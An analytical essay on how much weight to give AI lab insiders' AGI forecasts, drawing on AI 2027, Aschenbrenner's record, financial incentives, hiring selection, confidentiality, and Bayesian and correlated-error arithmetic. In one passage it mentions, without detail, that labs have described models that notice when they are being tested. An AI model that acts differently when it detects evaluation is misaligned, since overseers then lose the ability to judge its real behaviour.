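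The assessor of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay thought he had underestimated what AI would be able to do, while *AI 2027* has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred. This doesn't show that OpenAI made him a worse forecaster, because the two forecasts differed in difficulty. As he told Collier, *AI 2027* covers less time, which made it easier, but many more changes in the technology, which made it harder. From two forecasts by one person, we can conclude only that he achieved his best-known success without inside information, and that his accuracy didn't visibly improve after he had some.

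### Criticism of the model behind the dates

*AI 2027* supported its dates with a computer model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He says he is not an AI expert but knows how to build models, and this one had only about 300 lines of code.

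One of his main objections concerned "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings, however many there are, is then

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

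The time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, so a modeller who assumes this kind of growth has largely assumed the answer. In titotal's view, the authors had not justified the assumption. They replied that their model was flawed but better than the alternatives, and that publishing it let people like him find the flaws.

titotal praised them for their openness, and Lifland checked the critique before it appeared. In July 2025 Lifland moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He had never fully trusted it. The model gave December 2028 for superhuman coding, while he said 2030 to allow for mistakes he didn't know about, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

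From the start, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project agreed that the time horizon was a weak basis for such forecasts, because people who make different assumptions about superexponential growth get vastly different dates. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help. If the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the time needed to go from today's uplift $u$ to the uplift $U$ at which AI can replace the programmers is

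$$D \times \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates give about 21 months, or roughly May 2028.

Inside information now enters the forecast through these inputs. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and the project derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. With those figures, the formula gives about nine months. Accepting them would move the forecast for full coding automation a year earlier. Kokotajlo didn't accept them, partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

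The project also tried models based on revenue and on time horizons, and all three models gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards answers they already believed.

Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow development, a late arrival won't count against the forecasts, and it will be hard to say what the date would have been otherwise.

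### The record of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays contain near-term claims about money and electricity that are easier to check than his claims about AGI. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions as of mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Later data change some of the details.

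Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to draw about one gigawatt around 2026, and worldwide investment in AI to reach about $500 billion that year. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Some of that is not for AI, but the total is well above the $500 billion he expected.

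Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about revenue. He thought a big technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Jamie Harris, in *How did Leopold do* (2026), called this his clearest miss, because the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. Sales then grew very fast. Harris put Anthropic at about $20 billion in the spring, and Reuters reported three times that for the end of July. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion. Aschenbrenner's prediction was perhaps only months too early.

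| Prediction | Evidence in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of about 1 gigawatt around 2026 | 946 megawatts in September | On track |
| $500 billion of investment in 2026 | About $725 billion planned by four companies | Exceeded |
| $100 billion a year from AI at one company by mid-2026 | Nearly $70 billion in September, if reports are right | Late |
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True on many tests, less clear in whole jobs | Loosely met |
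| Open models fall further behind the labs | About three to six months behind | Probably wrong |
| AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | No AGI yet | Open |

The scorecard did not give him full credit on capability, because models reached the test scores he expected but did not feel like the shocking leap he had described.

His worst prediction, about open models, matters most for judging insiders because it depended most on the value of the labs' secrets. He expected secret methods to give the labs a growing advantage over these models, and someone who has worked at OpenAI ought to have a good idea of how valuable its secrets are. His best forecasts, of computing power and investment, extended public trends and relied least on inside knowledge.

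Readers of Harris's evaluation dispute its verdict on open models more than any other, but the gap between open and closed models has not grown in the way Aschenbrenner expected.

### What the profits of Aschenbrenner's fund can show

After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on his view of AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, far more than the American stock market. This is some evidence of skill, because investors can lose money by being wrong and a fund's returns are harder to reinterpret afterwards than an essay's predictions.

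But the fund can make money even if AGI does not arrive soon. It profits if the companies it has invested in, such as suppliers of chips and electricity, become worth more than other investors expected. That could happen because AGI is two years away, because many people wrongly believe that it is, or because AI is an ordinary but profitable technology.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AGI will arrive by 2028 and that it will take much longer. Suppose also that a fund like this would do very well 80% of the time if AGI were close, and 60% of the time if it were not, since the labs would be buying chips either way. After seeing the profits, the reader should give the early date a probability of

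$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

So excellent returns would raise the probability only from 50% to 57%. Half a year is also a short record for a fund that makes large bets on one industry, and we hear about such funds mainly when they succeed. The returns support Aschenbrenner's claim that investors underestimated the demand for chips and power, but they are little evidence about whether AI can do a researcher's job in 2027.

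### Former insiders contradict one another

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. FutureSearch quotes him as answering "Actually making it work" when asked what was holding back AI agents. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so his estimate may have changed.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and longtime chief scientist, spoke to Patel a month later. He expected that in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045, AI would be able to learn as well as a person. He thought that making current systems larger would not be enough and that the field needed new ideas. Bob McGrew said nearly the opposite in his interview for Sequoia Capital, arguing that the breakthroughs needed for AGI have already been made.

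Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy. He has been wrong before about what these models would learn to do, but he has worked inside a big AI company for longer than most of the people who disagree with him.

Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Karpathy and Sutskever are especially useful to compare because all four left OpenAI in the first half of 2024, so their inside knowledge comes from the same company and became outdated at about the same time. Sutskever almost certainly saw the most, and his predicted range extends furthest into the future. Differing definitions explain only a little of their disagreement. Kokotajlo requires AI to match top experts at virtually everything, which is at least as demanding as Sutskever's standard, but he still gives an earlier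 date.

Former insiders disagree so much that many of them must be badly wrong. Kokotajlo's median for AGI is about 2029, and Karpathy's date is about 2035. If AGI arrives between those years, their errors will add up to six years, and if it arrives earlier or later, the errors will add up to more. Their average error will therefore be at least three years, so a reader who picked one of them at random, trusting only that he had worked at OpenAI, should expect to be wrong by at least that much.

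Having worked at OpenAI is therefore no reason to believe one of these people over another. Anyone who quotes Kokotajlo as a former insider to show that AGI is close has to explain why Karpathy's experience at the same company counts for less. Kokotajlo might have a better forecasting record, a clearer model or a stronger argument, but that would then be the reason to believe him, rather than his job. His readiness to give up his OpenAI shares suggests that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

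Kokotajlo and his colleagues treat the opinions of lab staff similarly. Their April 2026 update mentions company researchers they respect who expect AI research to be automated even sooner than Kokotajlo's team does. The team gave these views only a little weight because many other researchers expect it to take longer. They add that if nobody at the companies thought full coding automation was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some researchers do think so is weaker evidence, because in an industry with thousands of researchers, a few will believe almost any predicted date.

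## Do money, selection and company culture bias insiders' forecasts?

Lab employees often own shares in their company, and those shares gain value when investors expect fast AI progress. Labs need investors to expect fast progress when they raise money or prepare to go public, and the same expectation helps them compete for scarce researchers. An insider who says AGI is two years away serves these interests, even if she sincerely believes it.

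Leaders have a far stronger financial incentive than their staff to exaggerate in public. Suppose a bold forecast raises a company's value by 0.01%. An employee with $5 million in shares gains $500, while a founder with $5 billion gains $500,000. The employee therefore has little reason to exaggerate. Her shares may still influence what she believes, because it is more pleasant to think they will double than that they will halve.

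### The case against deferring to industry leaders

In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders. They wrote it after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had been assuring people that bigger models would keep bringing gains, but many were now promoting a different method, which lets a model do more computation before it answers.

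Narayanan and colleagues granted that insiders see unreleased models, but thought this put them at most a few months ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. They also gave technical expertise little weight, arguing that universities have as much of it and that extending a trend line doesn't require much. In their view, AI's future also depends on whether building larger models makes business sense and what society will tolerate, which technical people tend to neglect. They therefore saw no strong reason to give insiders extra weight, and an obvious reason to give them less, because insiders have a commercial interest in what they predict.

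Their estimate of a few months is close to Buck's, but other parts of the argument have less support. The essay gives no basis for its claim about university expertise, and a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, asked for one. Its evidence of the leaders' poor record is mainly a decade of over-optimism about self-driving cars. The authors suggested that someone systematically check prominent insiders' predictions from the previous ten years.

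Their main example of self-interest was Ilya Sutskever. He had reason to praise scaling, or building ever larger models, while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money. By late 2024 he ran a start-up with much less money than its rivals and was saying that the age of scaling had ended. TIME noted that a failure of scaling would help his new company catch up.

The change suited his interests, but if he had kept praising scaling, critics could have accused him of protecting the reputation he had built on it. The labs were also having real trouble with their larger models, so he may simply have been responding to the evidence. A motive is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

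Andrew Ho had financial interests on both sides. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. The next day, he publicly advised his former colleagues to sell shares if they could, because he thought the leading labs were overvalued. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he couldn't yet sell. He would lose $350,000 if their price fell by 50%, which he considered plausible.

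However, Ho was also starting a company to sell training data to the labs. He thinks AI has advanced fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and that the next gains will have to come from work that needs judgement. His company plans to sell data for that work. His forecast might lower the value of his shares, but it also helps him find customers.

### What does giving up money show?

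Some insiders have taken financial risks to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. TIME reported that he risked losing shares worth about $2 million, which he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI told former staff in May 2024 that it had not cancelled any shares they had already earned and would not do so. But he didn't know he would keep his shares when he refused to sign, so his refusal is nearly as good a sign of sincerity as if he had lost the money.

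The risk Kokotajlo took is a sign that he sincerely wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. He wrote at the time that he wanted to keep that freedom and was not yet sure what he would want to say. He did not take the risk to back a particular date for AGI.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that its staff have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

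Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He later told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He gave no probability in either statement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about what staff believe. Hubinger estimated the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but that period runs to 2036, well past the end of Coxon's decade.

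Economists call an action like Coxon's a costly signal, because someone who was only pretending would expect to lose more than they gained by it. It makes it very unlikely that he gave his warning to raise the value of his Anthropic shares, but it doesn't rule out other rewards. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and a former insider who warns of danger may gain admirers and job offers.

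The effect on accuracy is smaller than the effect on sincerity. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that an insider means what he says. Suppose also that predictions like his come true 40% of the time if they are sincere and 10% of the time if they aren't. The reader should then give this one a probability of

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 28\%$$

If the insider gives up a fortune and the reader becomes 95% sure of his sincerity, the figure rises to about 39%. The figure can't exceed 40%, however large the sacrifice, because sincere insiders are right 40% of the time. Some followers of the American preacher William Miller were clearly sincere in 1844 when they left their crops in the fields because he had taught them that the world was about to end.

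Ho and Coxon both worked at OpenAI, left their last lab in the summer of 2026, and said things that could reduce the value of shares they still owned. Coxon thinks the labs are racing towards AI that improves itself. Ho doubts that AI can do this soon, because he thinks models are bad at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter. Both appear to be sincere, but at least one of them is wrong about a central question in AI forecasting.

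A warning about extinction is also not clearly against a lab's interest. It may encourage governments to restrict the company, but it also implies that the company's product will be extraordinarily powerful. Coxon denied that such talk was a marketing stunt. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he said that executives downplay their fears to the press to sound sensible but admit them in private.

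Much of the evidence Coxon cited was available to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and labs have publicly described models that notice when someone is testing them. As an insider, he could mainly add an account of what his colleagues believed. Narayanan and colleagues had similarly thought that earlier whistleblowers revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety, but mostly speculated like everyone else about the dangers of the models themselves.

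### What confidentiality keeps from the public

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an unusually strict agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted on Willison's blog, saw a copy. The agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the ban would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

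OpenAI changed its position within days of Piper's report. NBC Los Angeles reported that a spokesperson told CNBC the company was "incredibly sorry". According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. But a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out, and Vox reported that most departing employees had given in.

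Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was satisfied with OpenAI or afraid of losing her shares. OpenAI has since released most former staff from the ban on criticism. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and they cover much of what a forecaster would most like to know, such as training results. Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined.

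Current employees have other reasons to keep quiet. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, so anyone who speaks out may lose large future payments. Internal complaints also go through OpenAI's legal team. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, keeps a list of insider disclosures, including a December 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI suppressed economic research on job losses from AI. If the report is accurate, outsiders were missing evidence on a subject that lab leaders often make predictions about.

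Secrecy can make the public expect AGI too early or too late, depending on what the labs are hiding. In 2024 the labs were slow to admit that larger models had disappointed them, so outsiders who trusted their earlier assurances probably expected too much from the next models. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that companies found it easier to admit the problem after one of them did, and after OpenAI's o1 gave them another method to talk about. OpenAI's earlier secrecy about o1 had the opposite effect, because it hid a reason to expect faster progress.

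### Who joins a lab, and who leaves?

People who expect AGI within a few years have a strong reason to work where it is being built, while those who think it is fifty years away may prefer a university or a bank. Lab staff would then agree with one another partly because of what they believed when they applied.

Suppose 20% of qualified researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a lab. They will make up this share of its staff:

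$$\frac{0.2 \times 4}{0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1} = 50\%$$

In this example, nobody has changed their mind since joining, but an outsider who learned that half the staff expected AGI soon might think something they saw at work had convinced them.

Kokotajlo's history fits this pattern, since his median for AGI had already reached 2029 before OpenAI hired him. Pay in shares may strengthen the effect, because it is worth most to someone who expects the company to succeed. In 2005 the economists Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer studied why many American companies gave share options to ordinary staff. The data fitted better with companies using the options to attract optimistic employees and keep existing staff than with companies using them to make people work harder, an explanation the economists rejected.

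Departures also change the mix of views at a lab. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody's views have changed. Some who leave join another lab, as Coxon did, so each lab may gradually collect people who think alike.

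Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well. He told WIRED that his Anthropic colleagues talked of the "endgame" and agreed that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". The two labs build similar models and publish similar test results, so private information is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Hiring and office culture seem more likely causes, although this is the impression of one person who spent only four months at Anthropic.

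Culture can also reduce what a large number of opinions is worth. If colleagues read the same internal messages and persuade one another, their errors will be similar. When any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. Nobody has published the real correlation for any lab.

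None of this means the staff are wrong. People who took the trend lines seriously in 2020 and joined a lab because of them were right about much of what followed, and a lab full of such people may have good judgement. In surveys, AI industry staff forecast much like other experts, so selection can't have had a very large effect across the whole industry. But agreement among a lab's employees is weaker evidence if many of them already agreed before they were hired.

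### Does being close to the work make people too optimistic?

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average they expected to need 34 days and took 56. They also guessed how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, and their average guess of 49 days was still too short.

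When the researchers asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, they mostly described their plans and rarely mentioned how similar tasks had gone before. People who had to connect their past experience to the present task made much more realistic predictions. People were optimistic about their own finishing times, but observers predicting when someone else would finish tended to overestimate the time needed.

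An engineer who says that her team will finish a new model by June is in the students' position. She knows the plan in detail, so she can easily picture it working. An outsider who knows only that the last three models were late may forecast the date better. The effect should be weaker for AGI, because no team has a complete plan for building it. The planning fallacy also can't be the main influence on forecasts of AI capabilities in general, since specialists in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress.

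A trial by METR is closer to AI work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks from those projects. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Even after finishing, they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

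METR also asked outsiders for predictions, and they were further from the truth than the programmers. Machine-learning researchers expected a time saving of 38% and economists expected 39%. Critics of the labs could cite the programmers' error as evidence that people who use AI every day overrate it, but the outsiders overrated it more. This reverses the pattern in Buehler's studies, where observers were more cautious than the people doing the work. The programmers' knowledge of their own projects probably protected them from some of the general enthusiasm about AI.

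The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. It is also out of date as a measure of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. In February 2026 METR published early results from a follow-up that began in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some refused to take part.

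The first trial is still useful as evidence that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The programmers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. A similar mistake by lab staff would affect forecasts based on coding uplift, such as the AI Futures Project's. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the fourfold speed-up they reported in April 2026 was really about 2.7-fold, which is still large but would mean a later date for automated research. Nobody has published a trial like METR's from inside a frontier lab, so the size of the staff's error is unknown.

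### Do the builders doubt more than their bosses?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different relation between closeness to a technology and confidence in it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of American nuclear missile guidance, he wrote that the people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how uncertain those figures were. Officials committed to the missile programme who only used the figures had the fewest doubts about them. Opponents, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, had the most.

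MacKenzie drew this as a curve, with uncertainty on the vertical axis and distance from the producers on the horizontal. He called it the certainty trough because the curve dips in the middle. He sketched it based on his interviews, not from survey data.

If frontier labs follow the same pattern, researchers should be moderately uncertain about AI. Executives, investors and sales staff should be the most confident, since they rely on results that other people produce. Some evidence supports this. Industry staff in the economic survey mentioned diminishing returns more often than economists did, and AI company and policy staff forecast much lower unemployment than Dario Amodei had warned of. Executives in other industries tend to be overconfident.

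Other evidence doesn't fit. Ho says most of his fellow researchers at OpenAI expected AI to start improving itself soon, and the talk of "crunch time" that Coxon heard came from people doing the technical work. Several leading executives are scientists, so it is hard to say whether Amodei or Demis Hassabis belongs with the producers or one step away. MacKenzie was also writing about confidence in an existing machine, whereas an AI researcher may know every weakness of today's model and still be sure that the next few will overcome them. Hubinger combines doubt and confidence in another way, taking superintelligence seriously enough to fear it while admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for making it safe.

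Builders may learn to doubt a technology only if they see it fail. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that many machine-learning engineers have been shielded from failure. Their field grew up on advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so they got used to considering a problem solved once a system did well on a test. Engineers who build cars or medical devices learn that handling unexpected cases can take another five or ten years. If the argument is right, a hospital that tries to use a model may know more about its faults than the lab that trained it.

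Similarly, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported in 2005 that people who built climate models were sometimes less able to see the models' faults than other atmospheric scientists who used the results. She also found it difficult to separate builders from users. AI labs have the same problem, since their researchers now use AI to write much of their code.

The first AI researchers built AI systems themselves, and they were very confident. Open Philanthropy (2016) collected historians' explanations for this confidence. One was that the researchers thought they could find the general principles of intelligence in chess and apply them to everything else. Another was that they expected to work out fairly easily how people think. Today's labs have made some of their fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and a researcher who assumes that progress will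 be as fast in all other work could be making a similar mistake. The comparison has limits, because current models can already do useful work in many other fields, which chess programs never could.

Confident predictions about a technology also attract money, staff and allies, who then expect its makers to deliver, as Mads Borup, Nik Brown and two colleagues described in a 2006 review of research on technological expectations. For decades, for example, chip companies planned to meet the rate of improvement predicted by Moore's law because they assumed their competitors would.

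An executive who predicts AGI by 2028 may use that forecast to raise billions of dollars, buy more chips and hire better researchers, and so speed up its arrival. Her forecast could then turn out roughly right even if it was too optimistic when she made it. But if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had, a larger budget might shorten the search very little.

### Which biases make forecasts too early, and which too late?

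Several pressures on insiders push their AGI forecasts later, though people who discuss insiders' bias mostly mean that insiders predict AGI too early. An executive may want to avoid alarming regulators, and a founder with little money may want investors to think that new ideas matter more than large budgets. The table lists the likely effect of each influence on the dates insiders give in public.

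| Influence | Likely effect on dates | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, fundraising and recruitment | Earlier | The interests are real, but their effect on forecasts is inferred |
| A founder who has less money than rivals | Later | One suggested case, Sutskever |
| Hiring people who already expect AGI soon | Earlier | Inferred, apart from individual histories |
| Departure of the most worried staff | Later | Departures reported at OpenAI, effect on forecasts inferred |
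| Secrecy about disappointing results | Earlier | News reports about the labs in 2024 |
| Secrecy about new methods | Later | OpenAI's work on o1 |
| Planning fallacy | Earlier | Measured in students, inferred for labs |
| Overestimating how much AI helps | Earlier | Measured in open-source programmers, inferred for labs |
| Toning down fears in public | Later, or less alarming | Coxon's account |

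No published study has measured how much any of these influences changes the forecasts of frontier lab staff. Their relative sizes are also unknown, so although five of the nine rows are marked "earlier", we can't tell whether the combined effect is to make forecasts earlier or later. The combined effect probably varies between insiders. A chief executive raising money has more reason to give an early date than a safety researcher who has already sold her shares.

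A lab could measure some of these effects at little cost. To test the influence of money, it could ask staff for anonymous forecasts shortly before and after they are allowed to sell their shares. If those who sold moved their dates later and those who kept their shares did not, financial interest would be a likely cause. To separate selection from inside information, it could ask new employees for a forecast in their first week and again a year later, and ask outside researchers the same questions at both times. Any change that the outsiders shared would be due to public news. Anthropic already surveys its staff about how much AI speeds up their work, so it could add these questions.

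## How much should an insider's prediction change a reader's mind?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone who knows little about a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, how others rate the two experts (including their credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

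Goldman counts work experience as a credential, so a job at OpenAI or Anthropic provides one of his five kinds of evidence for expertise. But labs hire researchers for their ability to do research, without checking how accurate their predictions are. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because people award them to those who have mastered a field's methods and accept its basic claims. Being hired by a lab may therefore be partly a sign that the employee already shared its views.

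A reader can also infer an insider's interests from her job, and these are mostly a reason to trust her prediction less. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. The companies may have picked better drugs to study, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Still, a reader learns little when a company-funded report has no unfavourable conclusion, because 95% of them don't have one.

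A lab job doesn't give someone an argument or a forecasting record. Goldman thinks the record may be the best evidence a non-expert can get, and explains how non-experts can check it. For example, in 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, only a lab's staff can check claims about an unreleased model at first, but outsiders can check many of them once the model is on sale. If an insider is repeatedly right about such things, readers can conclude that she knows something, even if they don't understand how.

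### How far one statement should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by a given date, and an insider then says that it will. Let $a$ be the probability that the insider would say this if it were true, and $b$ the probability that she would say it if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new probability should be

$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a + 0.8b}$$

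The table compares two imaginary insiders. The last column gives the reader's probability if the insider has the chance to make the prediction and doesn't.

| Speaker | Says it if true ($a$) | Says it if false ($b$) | Belief after she says it | Belief if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive raising money | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Cautious engineer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |

The engineer's statement changes the reader's mind much more because she rarely makes it when it is false, even though she often says nothing about things that are true.

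The values of $a$ and $b$ are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any insider. Shares in the company and a habit of bold predictions should raise $b$. Private information that bears directly on the question should raise $a$ and lower $b$. A confidentiality agreement lowers $a$, because it stops people from saying things they know. A precise date and definition lower $b$, because people can easily make a vague prediction whatever they expect to happen. On 1 December 2026, for example, Sam Altman told an Amazon conference that expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He could have said this whether he expected AGI that year or only better coding tools, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

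Spending can help a reader judge whether an insider believes his own prediction. Dwarkesh Patel reasonably asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if AGI was imminent. But a company that expects AGI soon may still hold back, because buying a year too early could bankrupt it.

A reader should change their mind more when someone who nearly always predicts success stops doing so than when she predicts it again. In the example, the executive's prediction raises the reader's belief by seven percentage points, and not making one lowers it by fourteen. If Anthropic is like that executive, quietly changing its forecast for powerful AI from "late 2026 or early 2027" to "the next few years" was more informative than the original forecast.

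### Why a thousand insiders may count as three

A thousand insiders who agree don't necessarily provide much more evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, she learns nothing from hearing it again from a follower. Even if a follower sometimes disagrees with the guru, his agreement adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

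Most colleagues are neither blind followers nor fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that every forecaster's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of $r$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an error variance of

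$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)}{n}$$

Independent forecasts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which is why $n$ colleagues are worth only $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 opinions | Worth of 100 | Worth of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

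If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent opinions. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories at launch, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later put the number at about 1,337. If every signatory had given a date for AGI, with that same correlation between their errors, the 200 or so who signed after launch would have added about a thousandth of one independent opinion.

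People who rely on the same evidence tend to make correlated errors, a situation that *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses. Employees of one lab see the same internal results, use the same unreleased models, talk to one another and own shares in the same company. They may also have joined because they already held similar views. Some causes of shared error affect outsiders too. When forecasters overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests in the benchmark probably misled both insiders and outsiders.

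A reader who already has ten insiders' forecasts would learn more from people whose mistakes have other causes than from more insiders. If insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, ten insiders are worth 2.7 independent opinions, and adding another thousand raises this only to 3.3. Adding ten equally accurate outsiders instead would raise it to 5.4, if their errors also had a correlation of 0.3 with one another but none with the insiders' errors. Real outsiders read much of the same news as insiders, so the gain would be smaller, but they would still be a better addition than more insiders.

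### How long a record has to be

A long forecasting record would settle many doubts about an insider, but it has to be very long. Suppose she and a well-informed outsider answer the same questions, and her Brier score is better by 0.05 on average. That is a useful advantage, equal to the difference between always saying 50% (a score of 0.25) and scoring 0.20. On any single question, though, luck can easily put the outsider ahead. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 from question to question, the number of questions needed to detect her advantage is

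$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.25}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 200$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard deviation is an assumption. It would be smaller if the two forecasters usually gave similar answers, but then her average advantage would probably be smaller too.

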